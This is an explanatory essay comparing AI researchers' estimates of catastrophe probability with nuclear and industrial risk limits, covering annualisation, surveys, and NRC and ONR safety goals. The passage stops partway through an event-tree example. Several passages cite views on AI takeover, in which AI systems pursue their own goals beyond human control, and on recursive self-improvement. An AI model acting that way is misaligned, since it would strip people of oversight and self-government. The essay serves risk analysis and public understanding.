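# AI insiders' catastrophe estimates and the risk limits of other industries

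## Two kinds of number and how to compare them

Several people who run AI companies or do research in them have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works tolerate only very small chances of a fatal accident, and people who worry about AI often compare the two sets of figures. In September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, describes this as his personal view. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of industrial safety, suggested in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) that a member of the public should face at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of death from any large-scale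 industrial hazard.

Hubinger's 10% is a thousand times HSE's 1 in 10,000, but Hubinger's figure covers a decade and HSE's covers a single year. When both are converted to yearly figures, the ratio drops to about a hundred. The two numbers also come from different procedures and serve different purposes. According to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026), almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, while inside an AI lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

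### Credences and calculated frequencies

Hubinger's figure is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something, whether or not data or a model supports it. A credence that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is informally called p(doom). It concerns a single future event, and two well-informed people can hold very different credences about that event without either having miscalculated.

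Engineers who work under a limit like the British one start by calculating accident frequencies, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. In a simplified example from HSE, the main pumps feeding water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years of operation, a rate that comes from studying similar systems elsewhere. The reactor should then shut itself down, but the shutdown system fails about once in every 100,000 times it is needed. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 1 in 10 million in any year that the pumps fail and the reactor keeps running. The multiplication is valid only if nothing that knocks out the pumps can also disable the shutdown system, so assessors have to look for such common causes. They repeat the calculation for thousands of possible accident sequences and add up the results.

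There are no similar systems whose failures anyone could count to estimate the probability of the event Hubinger has in mind. Still, the two kinds of number differ less sharply than the pump example suggests. HSE concedes that engineering judgement has to fill many gaps in the reliability data, and that nobody can be certain they have overlooked nothing. It also warns against taking a calculated chance of 1 in a million literally. The figure means roughly that the accident is a hundred times less likely than one's own death on the roads this year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists expert judgement alongside historical data and models as a way of estimating likelihood. There is a separate dispute about how much weight an AI researcher's credence deserves as expert judgement.

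Probability estimates for some natural hazards are hard to classify as either kind. At Åknes in Norway, a rock slide of up to 100 million cubic metres threatens the popular tourist site of Geiranger. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* uses this case to argue that interpreting probability as a frequency is a fallacy when the data are so limited. The Society for Risk Analysis says more generally in its *SRA Glossary* (2020) that nobody can define probability meaningfully without referring to its different types, such as subjective and frequentist.

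The National Academies' *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000) separates natural variability from knowledge uncertainty. Engineers draw a curve for how often a river floods to a given level, which describes the variability, and then add error bounds to show how unsure they are of the curve's true shape. People usually give a p(doom) as one number with no bounds. A listener cannot tell from a 10% estimate alone whether the speaker has a worked-out picture in which things go wrong one time in ten, or has very little idea and is unwilling to go lower.

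Safety engineers deliberately choose cautious inputs, so their estimates tend to overstate the risk. HSE thinks some of its estimates for major accidents may be too high by a factor of up to ten. Open University teaching material describes a one-in-a-million estimate as an upper bound, with the actual risk probably much lower and possibly zero. A credence, by contrast, is normally meant as a best guess, with no safety margin added. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a lower bound on his credence.

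### Limits, and whom they protect

A risk limit, or risk threshold, is the highest estimated risk that a regulator or organisation accepts. For example, the specification for the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, required the chance of a tide too high for the barrier to be below 1 in 1,000 a year.

HSE, the British regulator, uses "tolerable" for a risk that people live with in return for some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will keep reducing it where practicable. Staying under a limit therefore does not make a risk acceptable in the ordinary sense. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, requires action to reduce a risk above the limit almost irrespective of cost. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) says that HSE has proposed such numerical criteria only for very limited categories of risk,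 chiefly those involving deaths.

A limit is the highest risk allowed, and the estimated risk is often well below it. HSE estimated that most people living near a nuclear plant built to its revised principles would face a risk of around 1 in a million a year, a hundredth of the 1 in 10,000 limit. Hubinger's 10% is also an estimate, and he did not offer it as a level that anyone should permit. Comparing it with the 1 in 10,000 therefore means comparing an estimate with a limit. Comparing it with HSE's estimate instead makes the gap about a hundred times wider.

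Limits also differ in whom they protect. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given activity kills one particular exposed person. For road accidents in Britain around 1990, it was about 1 in 10,000. HSE remarks that a national average for the risk of dying while hang-gliding, 1 in 20 million, would be meaningless because hardly anyone hang-glides. Its tables put the risk for those who do at about 1 in 670 a year.

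Societal risk is the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a stated number of people. In Britain, for example, fires that killed ten or more people happened about once a year when HSE compiled its figures. Societal risk can be low when the risk to an individual is high, and high when the risk to an individual is low. A plant in a remote valley may be dangerous for the one family living beside it but have almost no chance of killing a hundred people. A hazard that could kill thousands in a city may add very little to any one resident's risk of death.

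Human extinction would kill everyone, so its probability is both each living person's individual risk of dying from it and the societal risk of an event with the largest possible death toll. For a catastrophe that some people survive, the average individual risk is lower than the probability of the catastrophe.

### Converting to a yearly figure

Most industrial limits are yearly and most statements about AI are not, so one of them has to change. The annual equivalent is the constant yearly probability that adds up to a stated probability over a longer period. Write P for the stated probability, T for the number of years and *a* for the yearly probability. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *a*, and the chance of getting through all T years is (1 − *a*)^T. That must equal 1 − P. Solving for *a* gives:

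annual equivalent = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 10% risk over 10 years is equivalent to about 1.05% a year. The tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.0105. The table adds two more cases in the range that AI insiders have mentioned.

| Stated probability | Period | Annual equivalent | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 1 in 95 |
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 1 in 35 |
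| 20% | 30 years | 0.74% | 1 in 135 |

Dividing P by T gives nearly the same answer when P is small but understates the annual risk when P is large. For example, 90% over ten years is 9% a year by division and about 21% by the formula.

HSE estimated that five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries an annual risk of death of about 1 in 100. That is close to the annual equivalent of Hubinger's figure, although climbers choose the risk and endanger mainly themselves.

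An annual limit can also be converted into a risk over a longer period. A person at the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would face a risk of about 0.1% over a decade and about 0.7% over 70 years. The Open University material mentions a hypothetical 70-year lifetime as an alternative to the year.

All of this assumes that the risk is the same every year. That is a reasonable simplification for a reactor that runs in much the same way from year to year, but it may well be wrong for AI. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", and according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reprinted, he worries that AI may soon become able to improve itself to the point where it threatens humanity's existence. On that view, the risk would be highest around the time when AI gains that ability.

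Suppose, for illustration, that the whole 10% risk falls within two years in the middle of the decade. The risk would then be about 5.1% in each of those two years and close to zero in the other eight. A constant annual rate of 1.05% would overstate the risk today and understate it about fivefold in those two years.

Extending the constant rate past the stated period is riskier still. At 1.05% a year, the chance of catastrophe over fifty years is 41%. Someone who gives 10% for the next decade need not accept that figure, because they may think the danger will largely pass once the transition has gone well, or that it will grow. The annual equivalent puts two figures on the same scale and is not a forecast for any particular year.

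### Four questions to ask of any comparison

Under the strict definition that HSE adopts, a statement of risk must give a probability, the unwanted event it refers to, and either the period it covers or the situation that would cause the event. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk using "triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A percentage alone is incomplete under either definition. The answers to four questions supply most of what is missing, and the formula above helps with only one of them, the period.

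1. What event does the number refer to? Hubinger spoke of the death of all humans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could take in a good deal short of extinction. Industrial figures vary too. Near chemical sites HSE advised against building homes where a resident's yearly chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" exceeded 1 in 100,000, and the chance of dying from such a dose is lower than the chance of receiving it.

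2. Over what period? Amodei's 25%, as Axios reports it, comes with no period at all. Spread over ten years it is 2.8% a year, as in the table; spread over 75 years it is about 0.4%. Whoever does the conversion has to pick the period, and can move the result by a factor of seven without touching the original statement.

3. Per what unit: a plant, a flight-hour, a person, the world? Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. That figure cannot stand beside a yearly one until somebody multiplies it by the hours flown. Units also add up. Thirty-five reactors, each with a 1 in a million yearly chance of a large accident, have a joint chance of about 1 in 29,000. Hubinger's estimate already covers the whole world and every AI developer in it, so it is not the risk from one company or one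 model.

4. On what condition? Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has joined its board, told readers what he expects if developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without more robust alignment: a permanent loss of control, after which, Axios quotes him as writing, "most people could die". That is a statement about one branch of the future. To get an overall probability one has to multiply by the chance of ending up on that branch. A person who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, holds an overall credence of 10% (leaving aside other routes to extinction), and could truthfully report either 20% or 10%. Calculated accident frequencies have conditions of their own. HSE offers its assurance about reactors provided that the plant is well built, well maintained and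 satisfactorily operated.

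## What AI company leaders and researchers have said

Hubinger published his estimate in reply to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon, a mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. In posts on X quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability. He also said that many executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Outsiders cannot check this claim.

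Coxon insisted that this was not a marketing stunt, and his finances offer some support for that. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left Anthropic with no shares because he had been there for four months and employees' shares vest after six.

Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He gave his own figure of more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making sure it acts as people intend). In a follow-up, he offered reassurance about present models but expressed worry about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). Financial Express points out that Anthropic as a company has not assigned a 10% probability to extinction.

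Coxon made the same distinction between present and future models in a CNN interview quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He said current models might do a lot of damage to infrastructure but are not intelligent enough to cause extinction. He also told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, so he seems to expect trouble sooner than Hubinger, who gave a timeframe of a decade.

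The resignation post had more than 110 million views on X within the week. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before an IPO that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and said they help the labs recruit. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes both him and Coxon, who admitted that he finds specific scenarios very difficult to convey.

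Others voiced support. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, wrote that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable" (NDTV, *Will AI End Humanity?*).

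The period attached to Hubinger's estimate changed as the story spread. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's figure as more than 10% within the next decade, but the summary at the top says "this decade" and credits the estimate to Anthropic's safety researchers in general. The summary therefore combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. A 10% risk over the roughly four years left in the decade is equivalent to 2.6% a year, compared with 1.05% a year over the ten years Hubinger gave.

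### Christiano's lectures

The most detailed account of an insider's estimate came from three public lectures that Christiano gave in November 2026. Besides his work at OpenAI, he had led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He spoke for himself, not for OpenAI. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) begins with the claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

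He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The definition does not require anyone to die. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but he would consider it a disaster even if everyone survived, because people would no longer govern themselves.

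He put no number on the three-year claim. He said any figure is somebody's subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model to consult and no set of similar past events. He did say the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way. He hopes the actual probability is much lower, because he does not expect developers to take the very fastest path, but he thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

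Wilkins (2026) reports a second figure in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, a news article on the lectures. Wilkins quotes Christiano as seeing a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment will stop his listeners from going about life normally, because they are "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage. That event is much broader than a takeover, since it includes people who survive an AI-caused disaster with their freedom intact but can't continue their ordinary lives. The figure already covers one year, and it is about nineteen times the annual equivalent of Hubinger's 10%. It is unclear from the two statements how much of that difference reflects greater pessimism and how much reflects the broader event.

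Wilkins opens by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so", which combines two of Christiano's figures. Christiano used the coin flip to describe the odds under a way of developing AI, and the one-year period went with his 20% figure.

Christiano gave a third number on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the same month. According to Patel's summary, reproduced in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. This figure could easily be mistaken for a probability of catastrophe, but it is a forecast of capability, and a system that could overthrow a government might not try.

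### Where the other figures come from

Amodei gave his 25% estimate to Axios in 2025. The other well-known figures are harder to trace. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* credits Amodei with an earlier range of 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome" and puts Elon Musk's p(doom) at around 20%, but does not say when or where either man gave his figure, or what Musk meant by doom. Musk's figure is best treated as hearsay until the original remark is found. A 10% estimate that people often credit to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot be traced to a first-hand statement, so the table below omits it.

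Hinton has given several figures. Axios reported his estimate of the chance of human extinction as 10–20%, a range he called a guess. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of dated quotations on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he actually thinks the risk of "the existential threat" is more than 50%. The site campaigns against building superintelligence and had strong reason to select alarming quotations, so it is useful for the wording of individual statements but not as a sample of opinion.

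Two more estimates come from interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are unrepresentative, with too many from safety teams. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

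| Speaker and post | Date and source | Figure | Event | Period | Condition | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Before 2025, Axios | 10–25% | "a catastrophic outcome" (Axios's words) | None | None | – |
| Dario Amodei | 2025, Axios | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | – |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Undated and untraced, Axios | About 20% | "p(doom)", undefined | None | None | – |
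| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 2024, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Over 50% | "the existential threat" | None | None | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Undated, Axios | 10–20% | Human extinction | None | None | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026, NDTV | 10% | AI kills all humans | Potentially within a decade | None | 1.05% |
| Evan Hubinger, head of Alignment Science at Anthropic | September 2026, Hindustan Times | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None | Over 1.05% |
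| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026, The Jerusalem Post | At least 10% | Human extinction | None | None | – |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026, Smartmania | About 50% | Human extinction | None | None | – |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 2023, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 20% | Most humans die | Ten years from building powerful AI | Somebody builds it | 2.2%, once it exists |
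| Paul Christiano | 2023, same source | 46% | Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" | Ten years from building powerful AI | Somebody builds it | 6.0%, once it exists |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | November 2026, Wilkins | "Maybe 20 percent" | Normal life ends: death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | None | 20% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026, Christiano | "A coin flip" | AI takeover | None | Fastest, easiest development path | – |

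Eight of the thirteen rows have no annual equivalent because the speakers named no period. Most rows also don't state what the estimate is conditional on, which may matter more than it seems. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects to single p(doom) figures because a person who gives a high number may think that nobody can prevent catastrophe, or that people could prevent it but won't. Two people with these views could give the same number but would disagree about what governments should do.

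Other researchers have given both lower and higher figures. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, gave a range of 10% to 90% in 2023. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said the same year that his figure was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%.

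### Whether they represent their field

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and one of the most cited scientists in AI, does not share these worries. According to Axios, he thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and that any p(doom) figure is a wild guess. He gives no percentage, so lists of p(doom) figures tend to leave out people who think as he does.

Surveys offer a less selective picture. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Its latest round dates from December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) replied. After excluding people they had invited by mistake,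 they analysed 1,580 responses.

Respondents to this question estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When the organisers pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or below, and interprets the spread as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything.

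An estimate of 10% is not unusual among AI researchers. Hubinger's estimate and the median survey answer are both near 10%, but his is more pessimistic because it refers to everyone dying within ten years. The respondents had no deadline and could include outcomes in which people survive without power.

The survey cannot show whether people inside the leading companies worry more than their colleagues elsewhere. Its organisers think it under-represents people at these companies, because the companies have published less and less at the venues the organisers used to compile their list.

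Despite their concern about extinction, the researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that question covered only the frontier, so the two results are not directly comparable.

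AI researchers know the technology, but few have any record as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore puts the same questions to specialists and to superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but this did little to narrow the gap between their estimates.

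Spread over the 78 years to 2100, the specialists' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000. Anyone who trusts the superforecasters' extinction figure will see a far smaller gap between AI risk and industry limits, or none, though I would not rely on that figure too heavily.

The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100. The institute asked again in late spring 2026 about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek describes these polls as the best attempt its writer knows of. It says AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

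### How wording and selection move the median

Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If people answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, the median jumps from one to the other as soon as slightly more than half of them say 10 or above. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so a modest shift in opinion could have been enough to double the median.

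The general question also specifies no period, so readers must assume one to convert its median answer into a yearly risk. In 2023 AI Impacts gave some participants a version that specified "within the next 100 years". A 10% risk spread over a century is equivalent to about 1 in 950 a year, a tenth of the yearly rate for the same risk over a decade.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the same people's forecasts. In the 2024 round, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The date was 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing. The organisers do not know why the gap is so wide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

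Selection can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event about AI risk at Harvard University. Beforehand, their median answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. But selection does not explain the whole difference, because the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later.

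The AI Impacts respondents selected themselves too, since nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 did not reply. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were *k* times as likely to answer as the rest. If *s* is their share among respondents, their share among everyone invited is:

true share = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

If *s* is 51%, the true share is 34% when *k* is 2 and 26% when *k* is 3. In either case, the median would fall below 10%. One participant in a discussion under a post by AI Impacts argued that even a twofold effect would be surprising, because the invitation said the survey was about progress in AI and did not mention risk. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured *k*. The bias could also run the other way if AI optimists are keener to answer questions about AI progress.

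Low response rates are common in this field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares its 2023 rate of 15% with 4% for a larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. The larger survey is apparently the one of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which, Portfolio reports, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Because the question was about their main concern, a researcher could name a different one and still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

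### The same percentage for different events

Nearly all the insiders' figures are 10% or higher, but the insiders agree much less on what event they are estimating. They present the figures as personal judgements about future systems, and Hubinger and Coxon both said that today's models do not pose the danger they have in mind.

Some of these events include others. If everyone dies, most people die, and if most people die, humanity has presumably also ruined its future irreversibly. A person's probability for a broader event must therefore be at least as high as for a narrower one, and the difference can be large. In 2023, Christiano gave 20% for most humans dying and 46% for an irreversibly ruined future, over the same ten years and on the same condition. Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly" therefore doesn't show that he is more worried about extinction than Hubinger, whose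 "more than 10%" covers only extinction.

In its broadest use, "catastrophe" can include events that the world has survived many times. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24. Their examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and the second could happen without killing anyone. NDTV reports this result as a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, directly after Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills all humans.

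Of the figures in the table, only Hubinger's and Hinton's from September 2026 are estimates of extinction risk over a stated period in calendar years. They come to roughly 1% a year, and they are the only ones that can be compared with a yearly industrial limit without guessing what the speaker meant.

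## Nuclear power plants

Nuclear regulators have published figures for how often a reactor accident may happen, which can be compared with an AI risk of roughly 1% a year. They range from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 million a year and refer to very different events, from damaged fuel to a hundred deaths. None of the figures below is a legal limit.

### The American goals

The United States licensed its first reactors without a numerical safety goal. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that the probability of an accident had to come down to "an acceptable minimum", but did not define it. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating the risk of an ordinary power reactor until 1975. Engineers instead calculated the consequences of pessimistic hypothetical accidents and relied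 on several independent layers of protection, known as defence in depth.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in the 1970s, began work on explicit goals after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. It adopted them in 1986. In words, the goals are that a plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives go with them:

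- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed for newer types of reactor converts these percentages into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. These figures imply assumed background risks of 1 in 2,000 a year for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 a year for cancer.

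Both objectives concern individual risk, so they are no stricter for a plant beside a large city than for one near a small town. In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested giving large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that one accident killing 1,000 people would count as much as about 4,000 deaths in separate accidents. The Commission left this weighting out of its final objectives. It also set no goal for contaminated land, and declined to add one after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

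The figure engineers use most is core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year in which the nuclear fuel overheats and is damaged. It does not measure deaths directly. In 1983 the NRC adopted a figure of 1 in 10,000 for a large-scale core melt on a trial basis. It dropped the figure from its 1986 policy, then brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for core damage.

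The NRC's 1986 policy included a proposed guideline of 1 in a million per reactor-year for a large release of radioactivity, but it didn't define "large". NRC staff spent years looking for a definition and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives behind it. The Commission let them stop looking, and in 1997 the staff proposed a guideline of 1 in 100,000 for a large *early* release, meaning one that occurs before people nearby can evacuate and could harm them promptly.

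United States law requires "adequate protection" of the public, which has no numerical definition. A plant that complies with the NRC's detailed regulations is presumed to meet this requirement. The NRC has pointed out that its safety goals were never a regulation, and in 1990 the Commission decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. A reactor can therefore run with an estimated core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000. If the owner of such a reactor proposes changes to the plant, the NRC expects those changes to lower the risk or leave it unchanged. The NRC also uses the goals to judge its own rules. Koessler and colleagues describe this indirect use as unusual, since companies in other industries more often compare a risk estimate directly with a threshold before they go ahead.

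### International and British figures

In 1999, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, proposed stricter targets for new plants. They kept the target for severe core damage at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for existing plants and set it at 1 in 100,000 for future ones. They also asked designers of future plants to aim for "practical elimination" of large early releases, which means making such a release either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. These targets do not bind national regulators. American manufacturers adopted the same target of 1 in 100,000 for their new designs, and the NRC praised them for this but declined to require it.

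Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets two levels for each kind of harm, adapting the three-band scheme that HSE uses for hazardous industries. A risk above the "basic safety level" is unacceptable. Below the "regulatory focus level", inspectors should stop asking for improvements. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets the levels for any one person's risk of death from an accident at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. For accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, immediately or through later cancers, the levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

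ONR tells its inspectors that this framework has no legal status. The law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, whatever the calculated number. An old plant above the basic safety level may keep running if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. ONR would still want a plan to reduce the risk, and would otherwise consider a shutdown. The binding numerical limits in British nuclear law apply to the radiation doses that people receive.

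| Yearly figure | Event | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 million | A neighbour within a mile dies promptly in an accident | NRC objective, converted | Goal |
| 1 in 500,000 | A neighbour within ten miles dies of cancer from the plant | NRC objective, converted | Goal |
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor | Core damage | NRC | Benchmark |
| 1 in 100,000 per reactor | Large early release | NRC | Benchmark |
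| 1 in 100,000 per reactor | Core damage at a new plant | IAEA advisers | Target |
| 1 in 10,000 | A particular person dies in an accident | ONR | Basic safety level |
| 1 in 100,000 per site | Accident kills 100 or more | ONR | Basic safety level |
| 1 in 10 million per site | Accident kills 100 or more | ONR | Regulatory focus level |

People debating AI often cite a risk of one in ten million a year for nuclear power, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others hold up as a standard. Only the last row of the table matches that figure. The match may be a coincidence, since HSE also calculated a frequency of 1 in 10 million for a single accident sequence in a worked example about failing pumps. If the figure does come from ONR, it is wrong to call it the maximum permitted risk of a meltdown, because it applies to accidents with 100 deaths and is not a limit. ONR's unacceptable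 region for such accidents starts at a frequency a hundred times higher than this figure, and the American benchmark for core damage is a thousand times higher.

ONR used to call the lower levels "basic safety objectives" but renamed them because it does not want operators to treat them as targets (ONR, 2026). Its list of changed values does not include the two for 100 deaths, so it apparently kept them from the previous edition. But the British figures may soon change. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed an "overly conservative" culture for disproportionate decisions and recommended that ministers, not regulators, decide how much risk is tolerable. According to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, the government has promised an independent panel on the question. ONR intends to revise its framework after the panel reports.

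### A small event tree

Engineers estimate core damage frequency by drawing event trees. Each tree starts with an initiating event, which disturbs the plant, and then branches on whether each system that should respond works or fails. The example below uses invented round numbers, but real assessments include all of its steps.

1. The plant loses its connection to the electricity grid, which happens about once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. The reactor shuts down automatically. Its fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, however, so water must continue to flow past it.
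2. Two emergency diesel generators should start and power the pumps. Each fails to start 1 time in 50. If the failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in 2,500. But the same crew maintains both and they burn fuel from the same supplier, so the analyst assumes that both fail 1 time in 500. Multiplying 0.05 by 1/500 gives 0.0001, or a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the plant loses both sources of power.
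3. A backup pump runs on steam from the reactor's own heat and needs only batteries for its controls. It fails 1 time in 20.
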